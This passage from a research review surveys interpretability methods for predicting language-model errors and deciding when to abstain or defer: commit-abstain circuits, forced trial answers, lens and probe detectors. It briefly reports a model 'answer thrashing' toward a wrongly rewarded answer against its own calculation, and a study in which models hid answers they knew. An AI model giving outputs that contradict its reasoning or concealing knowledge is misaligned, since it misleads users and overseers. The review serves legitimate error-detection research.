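A correlation needs more than one observation, so Harshavardhan used a different measure to score individual questions. This score is the 5th percentile of the cosine similarities between the directions of every pair of the 50 most active features at layer 10. It measures whether active features point in opposite directions, not whether one tends to be inactive when the other is active. Two features can have a strongly negative correlation even if their directions are nearly perpendicular. Harshavardhan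 acknowledges that the new score is a proxy for the old one. Layer 10 was also not one of the two layers where the groups differed significantly.

This proxy produced the AUROC of 0.689 mentioned earlier, compared with 0.808 for the model's top probability. The test used the same 400 questions, which excluded any with entropy between 0.5 and 0.7. This exclusion probably makes it easier for any measure related to entropy to separate right answers from wrong ones, so both figures may be higher than they would be on ordinary questions. It may also favour the top probability, which is more directly related to entropy. Still, the study gives no evidence that rivalry improves on output confidence.

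### The commit-abstain margin, component by component

Nguyen and colleagues measured a more clearly defined conflict. They calculated the margin $\Delta$ described earlier just before the model produced its first token, using a list of 17 tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unclear". The sign of $\Delta$ matched what the model did next in 97.6% of cases.

They split $\Delta$ into the contributions of individual components as follows:

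$$\Delta(x) = \kappa(x) + \sum_k v_k(x), \qquad v_k(x) = (u_{c^*} - u_{a^*})^\top c_k(x)$$

Here $c_k$ is the output of component $k$, and $u_{c^*}$ and $u_{a^*}$ are the rows of the unembedding matrix for the leading answer token and the leading abstention token. A positive $v_k$ pushes towards answering and a negative one towards abstaining. The term $\kappa$ includes the starting vector and any constant terms. The final rescaling is treated as fixed in this sum.

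The researchers tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three datasets, with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. KUQ includes questions that nobody can answer yet, such as unsolved problems. In SQuAD 2.0, some questions can't be answered from the passage, and in MuSiQue, some questions lack a document needed to answer them. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811. However, 27% of unanswerable questions had a margin of at least zero, meaning the model leaned towards answering. This share ranged from 11% to 41% across models.

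### How gating sorts the components

To find which components matter for this decision, Nguyen and colleagues gave each of the most promising 72 to 87 components in a model a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. They left the model's own weights unchanged and trained the gates in several steps:

1. They adjusted the gates to raise $\Delta$ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
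2. Starting from those gates, they continued training with an added pressure that pushed every gate open. A component whose gate stayed below 0.5 anyway counted as abstention-promoting.
3. They returned to the gates from step 1 and trained again with a pressure that pushed every gate closed. A component whose gate stayed above 0.5 counted as commitment-promoting.
4. They kept only components that received the same label in at least eight of ten runs with different random starting values.

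Components that only followed the pressure did not qualify. The remaining ones form the Commit-Abstain Circuit, which contains a median of 5.2% of a model's heads and MLP blocks.

The labels "abstention-promoting" and "commitment-promoting" are misleading because they depend on how a component's contribution differs between answerable and unanswerable questions, not on the contribution's sign. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a component contributes +0.3 on answerable questions and +1.5 on unanswerable ones. It always pushes towards answering, yet it counts as abstention-promoting because training closes its gate. Similarly, a component that contributes 0 on answerable questions and −2 on unanswerable ones would tend to count as commitment-promoting, even though it provides the warning signal needed for abstaining.

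This may explain why removing the commitment-promoting components changed 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. Removing them also lowered the AUROC of the margin by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.069 for the same number of random components. So despite their name, these components help models recognise unanswerable questions.

Amplifying the components gave results that fit the labels better. When the researchers multiplied the outputs of the commitment-promoting components by up to 3, the share of answerable questions on which models abstained fell from 0.320 to 0.210, and the share of unanswerable questions they answered rose from 0.296 to 0.418. Amplifying the abstention-promoting components raised the first rate to 0.415 and lowered the second to 0.197. The labels therefore describe each group's average effect when amplified, but they poorly predict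 what an individual component does on a normal question.

### Early commitment and late correction

On unanswerable questions, contributions towards answering accumulated until about 80% of the way through the layers, whether or not the model eventually abstained. In runs where it abstained, the total then fell sharply below zero. In runs where it answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through before it fell. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that this correction towards abstaining is often too late and too weak to reverse the decision.

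They also found that commitment-promoting components tend to come earlier. By 70% of the way through the layers, there were on average 2.5 of them for every abstention-promoting component. The ratio was above 1 in all ten models but below 2 in six of them. Because the ratio relies on the misleading labels, the running totals, which use the signed contributions directly, are better evidence.

Even the running totals count only each component's direct effect on the output. An early component can detect a missing premise and pass this information to a later one, which then lowers $\Delta$. The whole correction would then appear in the totals at the later component. A late change in the margin therefore doesn't prove that the model detected the problem late.

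Extreme amplification is also weak evidence about the strength of the correction. Multiplying the commitment-promoting components by 1,000 nearly eliminated false abstentions, while multiplying the abstention-promoting components by the same factor left many false answers. At such strengths, the amplified output overwhelms everything else in the residual stream. As with the known-entity features, behaviour far outside the natural range may not show how the model normally decides.

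One case shows how the total can hide useful information. Llama 3B was asked whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve how people with multiple sclerosis are monitored. A single MLP block in layer 19 contributed +8.27, more than the final margin of +7.94, while blocks in layers 21 and 27 contributed −2.29 and −2.73. The model answered yes. KUQ labels the question unanswerable because it describes an open research problem, although many readers would find "yes" a reasonable reply.

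In another case, the circuit's contributions in Ministral 3B added up to −5.22, but components outside the circuit pushed the other way, making the final margin +1.37. The output was nearly neutral despite strong internal support for both responses.

### A policy trained on the contributions

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small neural network on the contributions of the circuit's components to predict whether a question was answerable. The network also received summary statistics, such as the average contribution and the total for each group. The policy abstains when the predicted probability that a question is answerable falls below a threshold set on separate data.

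Across all models and datasets, its accuracy at choosing between answering and abstaining was 81.4%, 12.2 percentage points higher than the accuracy of abstaining whenever $\Delta$ is negative. The share of answerable questions on which it abstained (false abstentions) fell from 0.320 to 0.127. The share of unanswerable questions that it answered (false commitments) fell much less, from 0.296 to about 0.245. The table averages results over the ten models, and its false commitment rates are calculated from the reported accuracy and recall.

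| Dataset | Accuracy: margin | Accuracy: policy | False abstentions: margin → policy | False commitments: margin → policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 70.7% | 92.3% | 0.24 → 0.07 | 0.35 → 0.08 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 66.5% | 74.5% | 0.25 → 0.12 | 0.42 → 0.39 |
| MuSiQue | 70.4% | 77.4% | 0.47 → 0.19 | 0.12 → 0.26 |

On KUQ, the policy made fewer mistakes of both kinds, and its gain in accuracy was largest. On MuSiQue, it answered many more of the answerable questions but also more than twice as many of the unanswerable ones. If an error costs 50 and a review costs 5, as in the earlier examples, and every answer to an answerable question is correct, the policy would cost 8.8 per MuSiQue question, compared with 6.4 for the untrained margin. A more cautious threshold could change this result, but the example shows why accuracy is a poor way to choose a deferral policy when errors cost more than reviews.

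The policy's threshold also gave it an advantage over the margin, whose threshold stayed at zero. On MuSiQue, Llama 8B's margin had an AUROC of 0.875, yet the model leaned towards answering only 26% of the answerable questions. If the margins for answerable and unanswerable questions follow bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would give about 79% accuracy, the same as the trained policy. But across all 30 combinations of model and dataset, the same calculation suggests that better thresholds would add only about two points on average. The average AUROC on the test questions, which doesn't depend on a threshold, rose from 0.782 for the margin to 0.864 for the policy. Most of the improvement seems to come from information that the sum discards.

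That information may not reflect conflict. A logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the contributions, gained 10.6 points. It could do this by giving less weight to unhelpful components, whether or not strong contributions oppose each other. A direct test would compare questions with the same $\Delta$ and check whether models make more mistakes when the totals on both sides are larger.

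The closest competing method was HaMI, a detector that reads a model's full activations at selected tokens. Its average AUROC was 0.838, and the circuit's policy beat it in 23 of the 30 combinations. A network trained on the same number of random components from outside the circuit reached 0.757. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of repeated answers vary, reached only 0.529. It can miss an unanswerable question if the model gives much the same answer every time.

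None of these methods was a classifier trained on all of the model's output scores, so the comparison doesn't show that component contributions provide information beyond what those scores contain.

The policy also worked on two datasets that Nguyen and colleagues had not used to train it. Across these datasets and two larger models, it improved on the margin in all 24 combinations, by an average of 6.9 points. This is good evidence that it learned something more general than the style of one dataset, though the gain was smaller than on the original three datasets.

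However, its labels mark whether a question has an answer, not whether the model's answer is right. If a model says that Australia's capital is Sydney, the policy should class the question as answerable, as it was trained to do, and miss the mistake. A high score on unanswerable questions therefore doesn't show that the policy would catch wrong answers to ordinary questions, which a deferral system must also do.

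### Whether the signals are specific to missing knowledge

Components that affect abstention may matter for many other tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks from five models for six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. They then removed each task's circuit and measured the effect on all six tasks.

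With one method of finding circuits, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With another method, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits shared many MLP blocks. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their tasks, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next.

Li and Subramani didn't study abstention or use the gating procedure, so the Commit-Abstain Circuit may be more specific than theirs. But a comparison with random components is too weak to show this. Researchers could instead remove a circuit for another task, such as addition, and check whether the margin's AUROC falls by as much. Components with general roles could still help predict when to abstain, but their contributions would be harder to interpret as a conflict over whether to answer.

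Different reasons for abstaining can also overlap inside a model. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, studied how Qwen3-4B processes ambiguous questions, questions about invented things and harmful requests. They built pairs of prompts that differed only in the phrase that should make the model abstain. For example, one ambiguous question asked when the film Casino Royale came out, and its clear partner specified the 2006 film. For each reason, they averaged the model's activations over 64 prompts of each kind and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction.

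Adding any of the three directions in the middle layers could make the model abstain more often on answerable questions, and subtracting it could make the model abstain less often on questions where it should abstain. A direction found from one kind of question also affected abstention on the other kinds. Itai and colleagues conclude that the directions share a common component, which the cosine similarities between the directions confirm.

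This overlap matters when a system has to decide who should receive a case. An ambiguous question should usually go back to the user, a question beyond the model's knowledge may need an expert, and a harmful request calls for a refusal. A system could use a signal that mostly reflects the shared component to decide when to withhold an answer, but it would need other information to send the case to the right person.

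## Answers that change during step-by-step reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they can switch between competing answers over thousands of tokens. Layer-by-layer methods track an answer within the computation of a single token, while the studies in this section track it across the text, mostly by measuring which answer the model would give if it had to answer at a given point. If that answer changes, two incompatible answers had support at different points in the run, but not necessarily at the same time.

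### Forcing a trial answer

To get a trial answer, researchers cut the reasoning off partway, append a short prompt such as "Final Answer:" and let the model answer. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) saved one complete run for each maths problem and then took a trial answer at every 64 tokens of the saved run, so the trial answers couldn't affect the reasoning.

On one problem, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave the wrong trial answer 37 ten times in a row. A rule that stops after three identical answers would have output 37 at token 256. When the model continued, it reached the right answer, 46.

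Engineers use such rules to save computation. A deferral system could use the same readings to treat a stable answer as safe and a changing one as a warning. Both uses assume that a stable answer is one the model has settled on.

### Why a stable answer can be a placeholder

Mo and colleagues tested a rule that stops a run after three identical trial answers, provided none includes a hedging word like "wait". On a set of 500 maths problems, it stopped 1,477 of 1,500 runs. The answers at that point were right 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% when the same runs continued to the end.

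This is probably because the added prompt makes the model answer whether or not it has an answer. Mo and colleagues tested this by using two differently worded prompts at the same points in the same runs. The answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of a run and 16% in the final third. If the model had held a firm but wrong answer early on, both prompts should have produced it.

Two annotators also examined 134 cases in which the trial answers agreed on a wrong value. They judged that the model had settled on that value in 24.6% of cases and had not yet settled on an answer in 56.7%. The other 18.7% came from the format of the trial answer. These cases are from an exploratory test of one model that required the trial answers to agree only briefly, which makes unsettled answers more common.

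The two-prompt test comes closer to measuring internal conflict than tracking how an answer changes over time, because both of its answers come from the same state of the model. But Mo and colleagues used the test to explain bad early stops, not to predict errors in finished answers, and some differences between the two answers may only reflect sensitivity to the prompts' wording.

Requiring longer agreement reduces the bad stops but also most of the savings:

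| Consecutive trial answers that must agree | Tokens saved | Stops on an answer the run later abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 60% |
| 12 | 32% | 10.6% |
| 24 | 13% | 7.0% |
| 30 | 8% | 7.2% |

With 12 answers required, 216 stops came too early. In 155, the run would have gone on to the right answer, and in 45 it would have moved to another wrong one. Only 16 stops saved a right answer that the model would have abandoned. These counts leave out runs that hit the token limit. If those runs count as errors, the number of saved right answers rises to 57, still far below 155.

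Agreement among successive trial answers is also much weaker evidence than agreement among separately sampled answers, because each trial answer is based on the same reasoning as the previous one, plus a few more lines.

Mo and colleagues then searched 3,520 versions of the rule on two models and three maths benchmarks. They had set three targets in advance, ranging from saving 10% of tokens while losing at most 1 percentage point of accuracy to saving 30% while losing at most 3.5 points. No version met any of them. Only 40 kept the loss within 1 point, and these saved at most 0.2% of tokens. The 0.2% figure weights each combination of model, benchmark and random seed equally. When they pooled all the problems instead, the best version narrowly missed the 10% saving.

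### Whether a changed answer predicts an error

A deferral system can let the model finish and then check whether its answer changed along the way. Mo and colleagues report that in 736 of the 1,500 runs, the model settled on an answer it later abandoned, and that 84.2% of those runs still ended with the right answer. Overall accuracy was 90.7%, which implies an error rate of about 3% in the other runs, compared with about 16% in the runs with an abandoned answer.

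With the earlier costs of 5 for a review and 50 for an error, this difference puts the two groups on opposite sides of the 90% threshold for answering. Answering everything would cost about 4.7 per problem. Sending runs that contain an abandoned answer to reviewers who never err would reduce this to about 3.2.

However, reviewers would receive half of all the problems, and the model would have been right on five out of six of those. Harder problems tend to need longer runs, so the answer has more chances to change. The length of the run or the model's final confidence might therefore separate the two groups just as well. The counts come from one model and one benchmark, so they are only a reason to test abandoned answers as a signal.

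### Stability compared with confidence

Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, compared stability with output confidence on five models and five maths and science benchmarks. They took a trial answer after each reasoning step and computed its confidence as the geometric mean of its token probabilities:

$$C = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(a_i)\right)$$

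Here $a_i$ is the answer's $i$-th token, and each probability is conditioned on the earlier text. Stopping at the first three identical answers gave a wrong answer 64% of the time, and stopping when confidence first exceeded 0.95 gave a wrong answer 44% of the time.

Some of those runs would have ended with a wrong answer anyway. Min and colleagues found that the model would have corrected itself in 54.8% of the wrong stops based on stability and 42.4% of those based on confidence. Multiplying the averages gives a rough breakdown of all stops:

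| Result of stopping | Three identical answers | Confidence above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, but the full run would have ended right | 35% | 19% |
| Wrong, and the full run would also have ended wrong | 29% | 26% |

The confidence rule was much better at avoiding stops that came too early. The two rules differed little on runs that ended with a wrong answer anyway, and those are the errors a deferral system needs to catch once the model has finished. This comparison is only approximate because the rules stopped at different points and sometimes on different runs.

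Token savings also depend on where in the reasoning the system checks its signal. DEER, an existing method, checks confidence only at breaks in the reasoning. In Mo and colleagues' tests, a cautious version of DEER saved 28.2% of tokens and lost only 0.33 points of accuracy. They then varied the signal and the checkpoints separately, on the problems where DEER found at least one break. With a loss of at most 1 point, checking agreement at the breaks saved 3.9% of tokens, checking confidence at regular intervals saved 13.9%, and checking confidence at the breaks, as DEER does, saved 28.3%.

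Whether an answer stays the same may still be a useful signal in addition to confidence. PUMA, Min and colleagues' own method, checks whether to stop when a reasoning step largely repeats the one before it. To stop, it usually requires two matching trial answers and high confidence. In one model, removing the requirement that the answers match lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.3%, while removing the confidence requirement lowered it to 53.7%. But a system with fewer checks also stops earlier, which could explain part of both drops.

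### When the written reasoning and the decoded answer differ

A reasoning model's text may not show when the model reaches its answer. Li and colleagues, in the study that compared the logit lens with Patchscopes, tested this in nine models on seven benchmarks. At the end of each reasoning step, they counted the model as committed if the logit lens gave the right answer a probability above 0.3, and they recorded whether the right answer had appeared in the text so far. The two measures matched on an average of 61.9% of steps, with individual results from 4% to 92%.

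Comparison with Patchscopes suggests that the logit lens misses answers more often than it detects ones that aren't there. The logit lens alone detected the answer on 0% of steps in the middle layers and 1.5% at the final layer, so in nearly all disagreements, only Patchscopes detected it. These disagreements could also mean that Patchscopes gives false positives. The tuned lens agreed with the logit lens at least 99.2% of the time, but this is a weaker check because the two methods are so similar.

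Li and colleagues sorted the mismatches into overlapping types. In the most common type, at 58.0%, the lens reading hardly changed during the step. They interpret these steps as text the model writes after settling on an answer. Cutting off the reasoning at such a step left accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it off at a random step, which suggests that the remaining text often isn't needed.

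Another possible explanation is that the text may already contain the answer while the lens gives it a low probability, because the next token will start a new sentence. That is also a mismatch with a steady lens reading, and cutting the text there would also do little harm. Li and colleagues report that in 85% of these mismatches, the lens had not settled on the answer at least two steps before the text stated it, which makes this second explanation plausible for many of them.

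The match score tracks only the right answer, so it doesn't measure conflict between rival answers. If a model settles on a wrong answer and the right one never appears in the lens or the text, the lens and the text match at every step and the score is perfect. A deployed system could instead compare the lens's leading answer with the one in the text, but it might need a different threshold for each model. Strong contradictions between the lens and the text made up 7.1% of mismatches in Qwen2.5-32B and 28.9% in a version of the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

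### Giving up partway through

A system can also estimate the chance of success as the model writes and hand the case over when that chance becomes too low. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, define the value of a partial answer as the probability that the finished answer will be right:

$$V_t = P(\text{right} \mid x,\ y_{1:t})$$

Here $x$ is the question and $y_{1:t}$ is the text so far. A right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Abstaining, which could represent passing the case to a human expert, has a fixed value $r_\perp$. The system stops and abstains as soon as $V_t < r_\perp$.

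This is the earlier cost rule applied at every token, with $r_\perp$ as the threshold. Davidov and colleagues prove that, if the system knows the true $V_t$, quitting this way is on average at least as good as always finishing, or as applying the same threshold once before the model starts writing.

The dynamic rule can do worse than waiting, though. Suppose $r_\perp$ is 0.7 and a model starts with a 0.6 chance of success. By token 100, that chance rises to 0.95 in 60% of runs and falls to 0.075 in the rest. The dynamic rule quits immediately and earns 0.7. Waiting until token 100 to decide earns 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.85. Davidov and colleagues prove that the dynamic rule can't lose by more than the average gain it forgoes on runs that recover, which here is 0.6 × (0.95 − 0.7) = 0.15. The loss disappears if weak runs never recover, but the runs Mo and colleagues studied often recovered.

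To estimate $V_t$, Davidov and colleagues trained a small two-layer network on the model's final-layer activations to predict whether the finished answer would be right. This correctness probe may use signs of conflict but doesn't measure conflict itself. They compared the dynamic rule with methods that decide before the first token or at a fixed point, which was token 100 for the competition problems in OlympiadBench. The table shows accuracy on the 10% of those problems that each system still answered.

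| Model | Accuracy on all problems | Best method before writing | Best method at token 100 | Dynamic rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 33% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 69% | 75% | 91% |

These gains are large, but they come at very low coverage. With the earlier threshold of 90%, the system should still defer even the best tenth of Phi-3-mini's answers, while the best tenth of Qwen's are only just accurate enough to give. On GSM8K, which has easier school problems, both models reached 92% accuracy after abstaining on 10% of problems. A probe trained on either benchmark also beat the alternative methods when tested on the other, so it learned more than the style of one benchmark.

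Part of the advantage comes from seeing more of the solution, since the other methods decide by token 100 at the latest. When a review costs much more than the extra tokens, a system can let the model finish before deciding whether to defer. The most relevant comparison for deferral is therefore with the same probe applied to the complete answer, which the experiment didn't include. Using a fixed $r_\perp$ also assumes that reviewers are equally useful on every question.

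### Answer thrashing

In a few cases, the written reasoning alternates between two answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a document on the model's abilities and safety tests, calls this "answer thrashing". In the main example, the model repeatedly calculated that a triangle had an area of 24 but kept writing 48. It wrote that it was typing 48 by accident and that a demon had possessed it. Its last line of working gave 24, but its final answer was 48.

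The right answer was 24, but an incorrect label in the training data had rewarded the model for answering 48. Anthropic often found thrashing on problems with wrong labels, but didn't see distressed behaviour of this kind in ordinary pilot use.

Anthropic also traced the output "48" in this example to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem. A second tool, which describes activations in words, produced a description of a classic geometry problem with 48 as its standard answer. Together with the written calculation of 24, this is good evidence that both answers had support in one run. However, it comes from a single transcript, and the feature evidence covers only 48, the wrong answer.

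A feature for panic and anxiety was also active during thrashing, but it was active during many long runs whose text showed no distress. Anthropic estimates that it was active in about 0.5% of training episodes. The company later reported thrashing in roughly 0.03% of this model's training transcripts. A rule that deferred whenever the panic feature was active would therefore mostly flag cases without thrashing.

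Anthropic found that the same behaviour was about 70% less common in training transcripts of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. It also occurred on variable names in code, so the company now thinks that any kind of memorised sequence can cause it, not only wrong labels. The model usually recovered, but it sometimes gave up and returned an empty result. Across 40 examples, the average activity of representations for emotions such as "stubborn" and "outraged" rose at the first wrong output and stayed high until the model recovered.

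That timing could help a detector, but an average over 40 selected examples doesn't show how often the pattern occurs in ordinary runs. A program could also spot the alternation by reading the reasoning text, without access to the model's internals.

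## Comparisons with output confidence as a predictor of error

Published comparisons don't yet show that internal conflict predicts a model's errors better than a well-built measure of output confidence does. Detectors that read a model's internals often far outperform simple confidence scores, but much of the gap comes from other differences between the methods.

### What a fair comparison needs

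Researchers should compare internal conflict and output confidence on the same questions, using answers that the model wrote. If they supply the answers instead, the model may show signs of surprise at text it might never have produced, and those signs may be absent when it makes its own mistakes.

A fair comparison also gives both signals the same chance to fit the data. A detector with 100 inputs and thousands of labelled examples has an advantage over a raw probability, whatever the detector measures. Because a deployed system can use both signals at once, the most useful result is how much adding internal conflict to a strong output-confidence baseline improves error prediction.

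Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, came close to this standard, although they tested hidden states in general rather than conflict. Their baseline, $S^*$, combines five trained predictors. These use the answer itself, its format, its text, the prompt, and generation signals such as token probabilities and agreement across repeated samples. The researchers then added one more predictor, trained on a hidden state $H$ from 70% of the way through the layers, and kept everything else the same. The gain is

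$$\Delta_H = \text{AUROC}(S^* + H) - \text{AUROC}(S^*)$$

In one task, models had to name the catalogue identifier of a cyberattack technique or software weakness, and an answer counted as an error if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity.

| Task | Model | Hidden state alone | Baseline | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
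| Identifiers | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.944 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Identifiers | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.915 | 0.971 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.829 | 0.820 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Multiple choice | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.792 | 0.747 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

On identifiers, the hidden state predicted errors well by itself but added almost nothing to a baseline that was already close to perfect. For Qwen, a predictor given only the identifier the model had written reached 0.983.

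The multiple-choice gains are larger, but they depend on the baseline. Llama often generated an explanation with its choice, and when the baseline also used the explanation, the gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039. Removing the generation signals from both the baseline and the combined detector increased the gain but made the combined detector worse. A weak baseline can therefore make internal signals look more valuable than they are.

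Other controls also shrink the advantage of internal signals. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) found that controlling for output confidence removed an average of 60.3% of the signal in activation probes across 14 models. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states predicted correctness at most 3 percentage points better than features of the prompt, a difference within the noise.

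As a different control, *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) used probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, based on either that model's representation of the question or another model's. On standard tests, the other model's representation worked about as well. In mathematics, this held even for questions on which the models disagreed. One model's activations can't record a conflict inside another, so such probes are probably detecting how hard a question is.

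### TriLens and uncertainty at every layer

TriLens, the detector by Yang and colleagues, is based on the idea that attention and MLP blocks may favour different continuations when a model makes an error. At each layer, it applies the logit lens to the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, and records only the entropy of each reading. A model with $L$ layers therefore yields $3L$ numbers, from 84 for Qwen2.5-7B to 126 for Gemma-2-9B. A small neural network learns from labelled examples to predict errors from these numbers.

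The researchers used 10,000 examples from each of four question-answering datasets, half of them wrong, and kept 20% for testing. The table gives AUROCs averaged over five random seeds.

| Model and dataset | Perplexity | Entropy | SAPLMA | SEP | ICR Probe | TriLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B: HaluEval | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Gemma-2-9B: SQuAD 2.0 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
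| Gemma-2-9B: HotpotQA | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B: TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: HaluEval | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: SQuAD 2.0 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: HotpotQA | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: TriviaQA | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
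| Llama-3-8B: HaluEval | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3-8B: SQuAD 2.0 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B: HotpotQA | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3-8B: TriviaQA | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.89 |

Perplexity and entropy are computed from the model's output and require no training. Perplexity rises as the answer's tokens become less probable. SAPLMA classifies raw hidden states, SEP is a probe based on semantic entropy, and the ICR Probe uses how each layer updates the residual stream. A seventh method, based on attention patterns, never scored above 0.60.

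TriLens had the highest score in 11 of the 12 cases, averaging 0.909, compared with 0.788 for the ICR Probe and 0.681 for entropy. When trained on one dataset and tested on another, it still averaged 0.848. A plain logistic regression on the same numbers averaged 0.878, so the result doesn't depend on the neural network. The size of the lead is less certain, because an appendix lists the network's average as 0.869 under what is described as the same protocol.

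However, entropy shows how spread out a reading is and not which answer it favours. Suppose an attention block gives Sydney a probability of 0.98 and Canberra 0.02, while an MLP block gives the reverse. Both entropies are 0.10, exactly as they would be if both blocks favoured Canberra. To detect this kind of opposition, Yang and colleagues added the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two readings $p$ and $q$ at every layer:

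$$\text{JSD}(p, q) = H\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p) + H(q)}{2}$$

In the example, the divergence is about 0.60 when the blocks disagree and 0 when they agree. In the experiment, this term raised AUROC by only 0.001 on average and by no more than 0.006 in any case.

The researchers also measured how far each layer's reading was from the final one. This divergence predicted errors fairly well by itself, with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.89, but adding it to TriLens changed the average AUROC by less than 0.001. The success of TriLens is therefore better evidence for measuring uncertainty at every layer than for measuring conflict. The test doesn't rule out a benefit from measuring conflict between answers, though, because the divergence compares readings over the whole vocabulary, including many words that aren't possible answers. Restricting the comparison to candidate answers might show a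 larger benefit.

The entropy baseline in the table is also weaker than it needs to be. For Llama on HotpotQA and TriviaQA, the most informative single layer was the last one, where the lens reading is the model's output distribution. Entropy at that layer had AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.83, while the baseline had 0.67 and 0.59, presumably because the two scores summarise different tokens. Replacing the baseline with this better output score would remove more than two-thirds of TriLens's lead for Llama, but less than a third for Qwen on the same datasets. Part of the remaining lead may exist because TriLens was trained on labels and the output scores were not.

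The source of the answers is another problem. For HaluEval and SQuAD 2.0, Yang and colleagues used the datasets' own labels, which can't describe answers written by the tested models. For HotpotQA and TriviaQA, they mention a preprocessing pipeline but don't say who wrote the answers. A detector may also learn the style of supplied answers. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) found that raw hidden states reveal some of a candidate answer's wording, which a probe could use as a shortcut. TriLens reduces that risk by discarding everything except entropy.

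### Lens readings of models' own answers

*LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested lens readings on answers that six models wrote themselves. The classifier used entropy at each layer, along with the rank and probability of the token the model eventually output. A low rank in a middle layer means that other tokens were more probable there, so rank and probability come closer to measuring conflict than entropy does.

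The lens classifier's AUROC was 0.75 to 0.85 on TriviaQA and 0.71 to 0.94 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The models' verbal confidence scored only 0.51 to 0.78 on TriviaQA and 0.49 to 0.63 on MMLU. Verbal confidence is a weak baseline, yet on TriviaQA it came within 0.01 of the lens classifier in two of the six models.

Another test compared a classifier that used only earlier layers with one that used only the final layer. The earlier-layer classifier did better in every model, although final-layer entropy and cross-entropy were the most important individual features on TriviaQA. This is better evidence than the TriLens results that the middle layers add information, because both classifiers were trained and the models generated the answers themselves. But the earlier layers also supplied many more features, and the test didn't separate competition between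 answers from general uncertainty.

The advantage may not hold everywhere. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that a lens-based confidence score separated right from wrong answers most clearly at the final layer when Llama-3.2-1B solved school maths problems.

### When a probe and the output disagree

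Probes suggest more directly that a model may have the right answer and output another. In 2023, Liu and colleagues sorted such disagreements into types and attributed much of the probes' advantage over outputs to better calibration. Combining the probe with the output improved accuracy in four of the six pairings of model and dataset, so the two contained partly different information. The researchers attributed many disagreements to the probe and the output producing predictions in different ways, rather than to a model intending to output something it represents as false.

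*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) used a probe to choose among a model's repeated answers to the same question. This improved accuracy on every task, and it helped most when the model showed no preference for the right answer. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) gave eight models questions with four candidate answers each and used the models' internal states to identify which answer they recognised. Balanced accuracy was 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.28 to 0.40 on questions the models couldn't answer, and recognition stayed high when a model hid an answer it knew.

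Recognising the right answer in a list is easier than finding it without one, and a deployed system often has no list. Some of the gap also has a simpler explanation. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested whether models could tell if a conclusion followed from a set of premises. Qwen3-0.6B answered yes for all 1,200 conclusions, although half were invalid, while a probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

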